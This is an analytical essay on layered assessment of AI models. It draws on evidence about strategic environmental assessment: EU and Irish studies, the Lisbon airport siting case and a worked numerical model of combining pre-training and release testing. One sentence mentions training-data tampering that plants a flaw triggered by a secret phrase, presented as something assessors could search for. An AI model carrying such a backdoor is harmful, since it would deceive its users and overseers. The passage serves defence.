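Deployers learn things that no developer could, so information has to travel upward as well. The main formal route is the incident report. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm, and California and New York have their own deadlines. From December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act will also require deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems to monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents.

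Upward reporting has already led Anthropic to act. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led it to train a new filter, and it paused some training after its own incidents in July. In the second case, the people who learned of the problem and the people who could act on it worked for the same company. The American agencies that write both levels of study have a similar arrangement.

Much less information may pass between organisations. Amodei's uncertainty about whether Claude played any role in the Minab strike is one example. A military customer has reasons for secrecy that a council lacks, but a council also has little reason to tell its supplier's supplier about a mistake that might embarrass it.

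Incident reports miss small harms spread across many users. Suppose a benefits model misreads one unusual type of pension letter, which turns up in one claim in 10,000. A council that handles 5,000 claims a year would see the error about once every two years and would probably treat it as a fluke. If 2,000 such councils use the model, the model makes the same error about 1,000 times a year. No council has a serious incident to report, so nobody sees the pattern unless the councils send ordinary errors to one place.

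Someone there would need to know how many claims the model had processed as well as how many it got wrong. A hundred reported errors would be alarming in 2,000 claims but much less so in ten million. Both kinds of number could have helped the American agencies that listed AI risks to infrastructure without estimating how likely they were.

Someone also has to read the reports. None of the international experts in the Irish study could name an example of effective monitoring of either SEAs or EIAs. González Del Campo and colleagues suggest that, at least in Europe, this is because the law rarely requires anyone to check the results. Ireland has had an online portal for project assessments since 2018, but the documents are so long that extracting anything useful takes a lot of effort. An AI regulator that collected thousands of incident reports as free text would have the same problem.

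### When a second assessment is worth the cost

Repeating an assessment can be useful, because assessors make mistakes and a second assessment can catch what the first one missed. A system that assessed each question once and passed on the answer would lose this check. How much the second assessment helps depends on how it is related to the first, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a planned model has a 10% chance of a fault that would cause a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss with no assessment is 100. An assessment is worth that expected loss, times the chance that it finds the fault, times the share of the harm it can still prevent. Release testing finds the fault 70% of the time, but a fifth of the harm happens during internal use before release, so release testing is worth 100 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 56.

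An assessment before training relies only on forecasts and finds the fault 30% of the time, but early enough to prevent all the harm. On its own, it is worth 30. If the company does both this assessment and release testing, and their errors are independent, release testing still finds 70% of the faults that the earlier assessment missed. Their combined value is 30 + 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 69.2.

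Now suppose release testing would catch everything the earlier assessment catches. It then finds only another 40% of the faults, and the total is 30 + 100 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 62.

So the earlier assessment adds 13.2 if the errors are independent and 6 if they overlap completely. The 6 comes entirely from acting sooner, before internal use causes harm. With independent errors, acting sooner contributes 4.2, and the other 9 comes from catching faults that release testing would have missed.

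Most real cases fall somewhere between. Let *q* be the chance that release testing would catch a fault that the earlier assessment caught. The value of both together is

30 + 80 × (0.7 − 0.3*q*) = 86 − 24*q*.

*q* is 0.7 if the errors are independent and 1 if they overlap completely. Reusing the same tests at each level pushes *q* towards 1. If a company runs the same 500 questions on a small prototype before training and on the finished model at release, a fault that none of the questions touches will go undetected both times. The second run shares most of the first one's blind spots, so the two are not independent safeguards.

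A company can also lower *q* below 0.7 by having the earlier assessors look for what release testers tend to miss. They might examine the training data for deliberate tampering, which could leave a flaw that appears only when someone types a secret phrase. At *q* = 0.5, the two assessments together are worth 74, more than they would be if they were independent. If the earlier assessment costs 10, it is worth doing only when *q* is below about 0.83.

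Passing down conclusions can waste money and, worse, reduce what the assessments achieve. If release testers exclude every issue that the earlier assessment cleared, they find none of the faults it missed. The whole arrangement is then worth 30, just over half of what release testing would have achieved alone.

| Arrangement | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|
| Before training only | 30 |
| Release only | 56 |
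| Both, with independent errors | 69.2 |
| Both, if release testing catches everything the earlier assessment catches | 62 |
| Both, if release testers skip whatever the earlier assessment cleared | 30 |

With independent errors, release testing contributes 39.2 of the 69.2. If the testers exclude issues that account for more than about a third of that contribution, the company would have been better off without the earlier assessment. EU law doesn't let an SEA remove a whole factor, such as biodiversity, from a later EIA. That rule therefore seems sensible, even though it makes some assessors repeat work.

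These figures leave out false alarms, which are a reason to run fewer assessments. If the earlier assessment wrongly stops 5% of harmless models and each mistake causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That would cancel three-quarters of a gain of 6 and about a third of a gain of 13.2.

The size of the possible loss matters more than any of this. If the fault caused a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the earlier assessment would add only 1.32 even with independent errors, and hardly any assessment would be worth its cost. A council can reasonably accept a developer's figure for how often a model misspells a street name, but if a wrong recommendation could make a family lose its home, the council should test a sample of its own files as well.

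## Whether strategic assessment has changed outcomes

Those calculations assume that decision-makers act on what assessors find. Environmental planning is a good place to check that assumption, because EU member states have had to carry out strategic environmental assessments (SEAs) since 2004. Planners and consultants usually tell researchers that SEA changes plans, but hardly any can say how it affected the environment.

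Strategic assessment can work in several ways. Take a county plan that zones land for housing. The council can publish the required report and consult the public on time, which evaluators call procedural effectiveness. The assessment has substantive effectiveness if it changes the decision or its results. For example, the council may move a housing zone off a flood plain because of what the report found, or fewer homes may flood over the next twenty years. The council's planners may also learn to look at flood maps before they draw the next plan. Any of these results can occur without the others. A council can follow every step and move nothing, or it can move the zone and then let a developer build on a different flood plain.

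### Whether plans changed

An early study for the European Commission, COWI's *Study concerning the report on the application and effectiveness* (2009), relied mainly on governments' answers to a questionnaire. Of the 27 member states, 18 reported that strategic environmental assessment (SEA) changed the content of plans in some or most cases. Bulgaria dropped two proposed terminals from its national ports programme because they conflicted with protected areas. Other changes only added a chapter or fuller reasoning. Some planners revised the criteria for awarding funds but kept the plan's main goals and the way it divided the money.

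Ten years later, the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive 2001/42/EC* (2019) found that about 70% of respondents to a public consultation, and 96% of a smaller group of specialists, believed SEA had influenced the final content of plans. The 76 specialists weren't a neutral panel, since 54 were environmental authorities, practitioners, academics or campaigners and only 22 were authorities that prepare plans. Still, 96% of 76 is 73, so at least 19 of the 22 planning authorities must have agreed. The statement was easy to agree with, though, because one reworded policy would make it true. Many practitioners and local planning authorities also complained that SEA didn't affect final plans as much as it should.

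The *Second Review of Strategic Environmental Assessment Effectiveness in Ireland* (González, Thérivel et al., 2020), funded by Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, examined the documents behind ten recent plans, most of them chosen as examples of good practice. It rated substantive effectiveness as very good in five, good in four and in need of improvement in one. One of the five was the National Planning Framework, which the European Court of Justice later held to fall outside the SEA Directive. The planners and consultants interviewed for the review gave substantive effectiveness a less favourable rating, averaging 2.9 out of 5. Some planners had removed or weakened mitigation measures after consultation. Others had left the measures in the SEA documents rather than in the plan, so a developer working from the plan was unlikely to see them.

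Thérivel's *Effectiveness of English local plan SA/SEAs* (2019) reports that SEA improved the wording of policies and made the choice of development sites more robust, but had limited influence on the rest of the plan. Part of the reason may be that national rules required each plan to provide enough homes for "objectively assessed need", which left councils little room to change the number of homes in response to an SEA.

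Acharibasam and Noble (2014), in *Assessing the impact of strategic environmental assessment*, asked Canadian practitioners whether the SEA had informed the plan early enough to shape it. A third said yes and a third said no. The most pessimistic verdict is in *Taking stock of SEA effectiveness*, a collection from the Dutch environmental assessment commission of short papers by invited experts for a debate at a 2023 conference. Its editors, Sadler and Verheem, who had already reviewed the field in 1996, conclude that SEA "is not influential enough" and that researchers have gathered little evidence of how it influences decisions.

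| Study | Who supplied the evidence | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|
| COWI | Officials in 27 governments, with reports from local consultants | Any alteration that a government attributed to SEA |
| European Commission | 249 responses to a public consultation, 76 specialists, interviews in 11 countries | A respondent's belief that SEA had influenced the plan |
| EPA | Documents for 10 plans; 30 planners and consultants who had worked on 15 | Altered policies, zoning or mitigation, and interviewees' scores |
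| *Effectiveness of English local plan SA/SEAs* | 15 plans, 5 interviews, questionnaires from 11 planners | Changes to wording, to sites and to the wider plan |
| Acharibasam and Noble | 33 practitioners with experience of 52 SEAs | Agreement, on a nine-point scale, with statements about the SEA's effects |
| Sadler and Verheem | Short papers by invited experts | Each expert's own judgement |

None of these studies compared plans that had an SEA with similar plans that had none. Thérivel worked on the Irish and English studies and wrote one of the papers in the Dutch collection, so the agreement among those three is weaker evidence than it might seem.

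When the findings differ, it is often because the evaluators counted different things. Suppose an SEA leads a council to reword 30 of its 100 policies and move one of its 20 housing sites, but leave the number of homes unchanged. An evaluator who counts any alteration will record a success. One who counts sites will find that 5% of them changed, and one who looks at the plan's main goal, the number of homes, will find no change.

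Planners may also credit SEA with changes they would have made anyway. Some of the Commission's respondents thought SEA mattered less where planning was already open and well run. SEA's effect can be underestimated too, because planners who expect an assessment may drop their worst ideas before anybody writes them down. One Irish consultant said much of the discussion about alternatives never reached the documents.

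### Whether the environment improved

In the European Commission's survey, 73 of 76 specialists said that the directive contributes to a high level of environmental protection. The Commission was more cautious, pointing out that nobody can establish what state Europe's environment would be in without the directive, and that it might be impossible to show even a statistical correlation between the directive and the state of the environment.

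In Ireland, interviewees rated SEA 4.7 out of 5 for promoting long-term environmental protection, but hardly anyone had measured any such protection. The EPA review found that planners rarely monitored a plan's effects after adopting it, and several didn't know whether anyone was doing so. Most assessors started work on a new plan without reporting what had happened under the previous one. The researchers rated County Clare's 2017–2023 development plan highly in most respects but found room for improvement in mitigation and monitoring.

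The Wild Atlantic Way, a tourist route along Ireland's west coast, was an exception. Monitoring showed that visitors' behaviour mattered as well as their number, which people had thought was the main pressure on the coast. Local managers could therefore try to change behaviour without turning people away. This is good evidence that planners can learn from monitoring, but it doesn't show that the coast is in better condition.

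Researchers have no Europe without SEA to compare against, but they could learn more from differences between member states. In at least ten, the environmental authority's decision after an SEA binds the planners. In others, planners can override it, though they may have to give reasons. Researchers could compare similar plans under the two arrangements, first for how much each plan changed between draft and adoption, and then for how much protected habitat was lost in the following years. The countries would differ in other ways too, so the comparison would not fully isolate the effect of binding decisions, but it would still be better than asking planners for their impressions.

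### What institutions learned

EirGrid, the company that runs Ireland's electricity grid, reorganised itself after its strategic environmental assessment and has since considered environmental concerns in its planning without waiting for an assessor to raise them. Irish councils found it harder to keep what they had learned, because staff left or changed jobs between plans. Consultants can question a council's habits more freely than employees can, but they also take their knowledge with them when their contracts end.

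Government staff in Canada typically gave a score of 7 out of 9 to the statement that SEA had helped their organisations achieve broader goals beyond the plan in question, while consultants gave it a 3. The practitioners were neutral on most other long-term effects, often because they thought it was too early to tell or couldn't separate the SEA's influence from everything else their agencies were doing.

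### The Lisbon airport

In the search for a new Lisbon airport, an assessment moved the proposed site, a much larger change than rewording a policy. *Does SEA Change Outcomes?* (Partidário, 2009) gives the fullest account of the search's first forty years. Partidário designed the method used in that assessment, and so had an interest in presenting the assessment as a success.

Lisbon's airport, Portela, opened in 1942 on the edge of a city that soon grew around it. The government first considered moving it in 1969. A study completed in 1971 recommended Rio Frio, about 40 kilometres south of Lisbon, but the oil crisis and political upheaval halted the project. A study that began in 1982 compared 12 sites and recommended Ota, 40 kilometres to the north. In 1998 and 1999, assessors carried out separate EIAs for Rio Frio and Ota. An airport at Rio Frio would have destroyed more than 50,000 cork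 trees, which Portugal protects, and the government favoured Ota. It finalised that choice in 2005.

Ota's terrain and drainage made it an expensive place to build an airport, and business leaders were uneasy. In the first half of 2007, while a detailed environmental impact assessment for Ota was under way, the Confederation of Portuguese Industry sponsored a rival study. Its team began with what an airport needs, such as transport links, suitable ground and few ecological conflicts, and then searched all the land within 50 kilometres of Lisbon, whereas earlier researchers had started from a list of sites. In three months the team found a site that nobody had considered, a military firing range at Alcochete.

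A week after receiving the study, the government suspended the Ota decision. It gave the National Laboratory of Civil Engineering, a public research institute, six months to compare the two sites. A team of more than 50 experts judged them on seven factors:

- air safety;
- natural resources and risks;
- biodiversity;
- accessibility;
- spatial planning;
- economic competitiveness;
- financial feasibility.

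A cost-benefit analysis found the sites about equal, but the laboratory recommended Alcochete. In January 2008 the prime minister defended the choice by saying that Alcochete did better on four of the seven factors.

The laboratory's assessment gave the government a public reason to change course, but it didn't start the change. The industry study proposed the new site, and the cost of Ota and the public row over it made ministers want an alternative. Partidário similarly describes the industry study as having created "a political opportunity" to use SEA. But the laboratory could have confirmed Ota, and ministers could then have kept it without much embarrassment. The SEA therefore probably did decide between the two sites, though it played little part in getting the second one considered.

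The speed had drawbacks. Tension around the study led the team to keep its work confidential, which left the public and other institutions little chance to take part. The team also did not set out to ask whether Lisbon needed a new airport, because the government had asked only where to put it. Environmental groups objected to this. Partidário replied that the work on location and the related consultations had shown that the airport was needed anyway.

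Alcochete received conditional environmental approval in 2010, but Portugal shelved the project during its debt crisis. The next serious candidate was Montijo, an air base across the river from Lisbon. It received conditional approval in 2020 after a project-level EIA. That approval expired on 21 January 2024 without being renewed, according to *Presumed threat to Tagus Estuary Special Protected Area from a new airport* (2025), a report by Portugal's nature conservation institute, the Instituto da Conservação da Natureza e das Florestas.

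The government had already ordered another SEA in October 2022, from an independent technical commission that Partidário coordinated. The commission compared five locations, some alone and some in combination with Portela, and ranked the options on five factors. It consulted far more widely than the laboratory had. Partidário's *Assess airport and energy infrastructure projects with strategic thinking* (2026) reports that the commission consulted about 40 organisations, 70 experts in nine thematic groups and 150,000 online participants.

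| Factor | Best | Second best |
|---|---|---|
| Air safety | Alcochete | Vendas Novas |
| Accessibility and territory | Montijo, alone or with Portela | Alcochete, alone or with Portela |
| Health and environment | Vendas Novas | Alcochete |
| Connectivity and economic development | Alcochete with Portela | Vendas Novas or Santarém, with Portela |
| Public investment and finance | Alcochete with Portela | Vendas Novas or Santarém, with Portela |

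Alcochete came first or second on every factor, but it wasn't the best site for the environment. It is close to a protected area for birds on the Tagus estuary, which building there could damage. Building at Vendas Novas or Santarém would not affect any site in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected areas. An SEA can therefore change a decision without leading to the choice that is best for the environment.

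The commission delivered its final report in March 2024. A new government took office the following month and chose Alcochete, partly because the site is well suited to an intercontinental hub. On 20 March 2026 it confirmed a position at the eastern end of the firing range, which had received conditional approval in 2010, according to the Government of Portugal's *New airport location in the Alcochete Firing Range validated* (2026). The airport operator, ANA, was due to submit an environmental impact study that July. The government considered ANA's traffic forecasts too low and told it to revise them.

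Two SEAs sixteen years apart favoured the same site, which is some evidence that the site is a good one, but the evidence would be stronger if the same specialist hadn't guided the method both times. Neither SEA's recommendation was safe from a shortage of money or a change of government. The EIA for Montijo could establish whether an airport there was acceptable, but it was poorly suited to showing that Alcochete would be better. Lisbon's passengers still use Portela fifty-seven years after the government first considered moving the airport, so there is no environmental result to measure.

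### Time and money

Supporters also argue that SEA pays for itself by speeding up later projects. Governments reported costs to COWI ranging from €2,700 in Denmark to €100,000 in Slovenia, while British assessments of offshore energy cost millions of pounds. Irish interviewees put the range at €50,000 to €300,000, and the time of planners and managers was often not counted. The Commission gave up calculating the costs and benefits for the EU as a whole because nobody tracks them consistently.

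The saving on each project doesn't need to be large. Suppose an SEA costs €100,000 and 20 projects follow under the plan. The SEA breaks even if each project's own study costs €5,000 less as a result. If only five of the projects save anything, each of those has to save €20,000.

Such savings seem far from automatic. When Acharibasam and Noble asked practitioners whether SEA had made the next level of decisions more efficient, about 24% agreed, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral. One described an SEA that had identified best practices so that later project studies could skip those issues, but the agency never fully carried out the plan. Another had met developers who insisted on a large stand-alone study anyway.

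The figures for American solar power are more encouraging. In 2012 the Department of the Interior completed a programme-level study of solar energy on federal land in six western states and marked out zones where it would favour projects. In 2015 it approved the first three projects in one of these zones, at Dry Lake in Nevada. It reported that the reviews took less than ten months, under half the time earlier projects had needed. But three projects are a small sample, and the department was judging its own programme. It had also chosen the zones partly because they had few environmental conflicts, so projects there would probably have moved faster anyway. The ten months also exclude the roughly four years the department spent on the programme-level study.

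Australian law allows a larger reduction in assessment work. Pope and Cameron explain in Sadler and Verheem's collection that once the federal environment minister has endorsed a plan, the minister may approve projects under it without any project-level EIA. This is one of the main reasons state governments and companies volunteer for strategic assessment, but it also means that a particular site might not be examined again. Only 26 such assessments began between 2000 and 2022, and some never reached endorsement.

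### When assessment made a difference

A common complaint about SEA is that it starts too late. Respondents told the European Commission that it often begins after politicians have agreed on the plan, when environmental objections can do little. The usual advice is therefore to start early. In Lisbon, however, the assessment that mattered came two years after a supposedly final decision. It still made a difference because nobody had begun building at Ota and a change of site was still affordable. The deciding factor is apparently the cost of changing course, which can stay low for years after a large construction project is announced.

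The laboratory also had a real alternative to Ota to examine, while Irish planners often had no real alternative to consider. Some saw alternatives as an SEA requirement and therefore the consultant's job, and an official at the EPA said that standard "tick-box" alternatives were still common. If a consultant invents options that the council never meant to adopt, the council won't learn much from comparing them.

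It's harder to tell how much an independent assessor matters. The Commission found that the people who write a plan quite often assess it themselves, which made some respondents doubt the results. In Lisbon, a public laboratory working for the government recommended against the government's earlier decision. Its recommendation probably persuaded people who would have dismissed the industry confederation's study as lobbying. But ministers were already looking for a way out of that decision, so the laboratory's independence wasn't tested against a government that wanted a different answer.

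Pressure on the decision-maker may be the most important condition, and it's the one assessors control least. The Portuguese government faced a public conflict it couldn't easily end alone. González and colleagues suspect that planners in Ireland have become more open to SEA partly because opponents keep challenging projects in court.

Many of the Commission's respondents thought SEA worked best on detailed local plans, whose effects are easier to predict. Others argued that it was most needed for national strategies, where planners still have the most choice.

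All of this rests heavily on cases that people remember because they went well. To test these conditions, researchers would also have to look for plans that met them but did not change. In the earlier debate over Lisbon's airport, in 1998 and 1999, the government had two real candidate sites, an assessment of each and no final decision, yet it chose the site that it abandoned nine years later.

### The case that SEA mostly refines decisions

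Sceptics think that SEA usually just refines decisions that have already been made. Thomas Fischer, a professor of environmental assessment at Liverpool, supplies some of their evidence in Askham and Fothergill's *Strategic Impact Assessment* (2022), an issue of a British professional journal. Fischer rates SEA's effect on British plans as low to moderate and says it mainly fine-tunes policies. When environmental and economic aims conflict, the environmental aims tend to lose. Fischer also sees little sign that SEA has changed how planners think.

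Plans can also carry over older decisions about individual projects. A Czech consultant told COWI that road projects that had waited for years under the older EIA rules reappeared in new plans, and the SEA came afterwards. The Irish tiering study found that developers used an SEA's choice of site more than its mitigation measures, and SEA's record on cumulative effects is poor. Even Partidário, an enthusiast, thinks that most SEAs worldwide merely gather data or comply with the law, and that governments often "staple" the report to a policy whose aims don't change.

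Refining a plan can still be worth the money. If an SEA moves one housing estate off a flood plain, its future residents benefit a good deal, even if the council builds just as many homes. González and colleagues suggest that keeping development off a few sensitive sites could be enough to cover an SEA's cost. A sceptic can answer that a competent planner, or the EIA for the estate, would have caught the problem anyway. Neither side can settle this without a comparison group, but the sceptics clearly have the stronger case on goals and budgets, which SEA seldom changes.

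SEA's supporters disagree about the remedy. Partidário wants it to drop the habits of EIA, concentrate on a few factors that matter to the decision, and become something decision-makers want. Several experts in Sadler and Verheem's collection agree that legal formalities hold it back, but the collection's recommendations also include stronger laws and fewer exemptions. Fischer thinks SEA can be effective "if this is what the legislator and decision makers actually want". But the plans most in need of scrutiny often belong to decision-makers who don't want an assessment. A legal duty can't make a minister change a plan, but it puts the alternatives and their effects on the public record, where an opponent, a court or a later government can use them.
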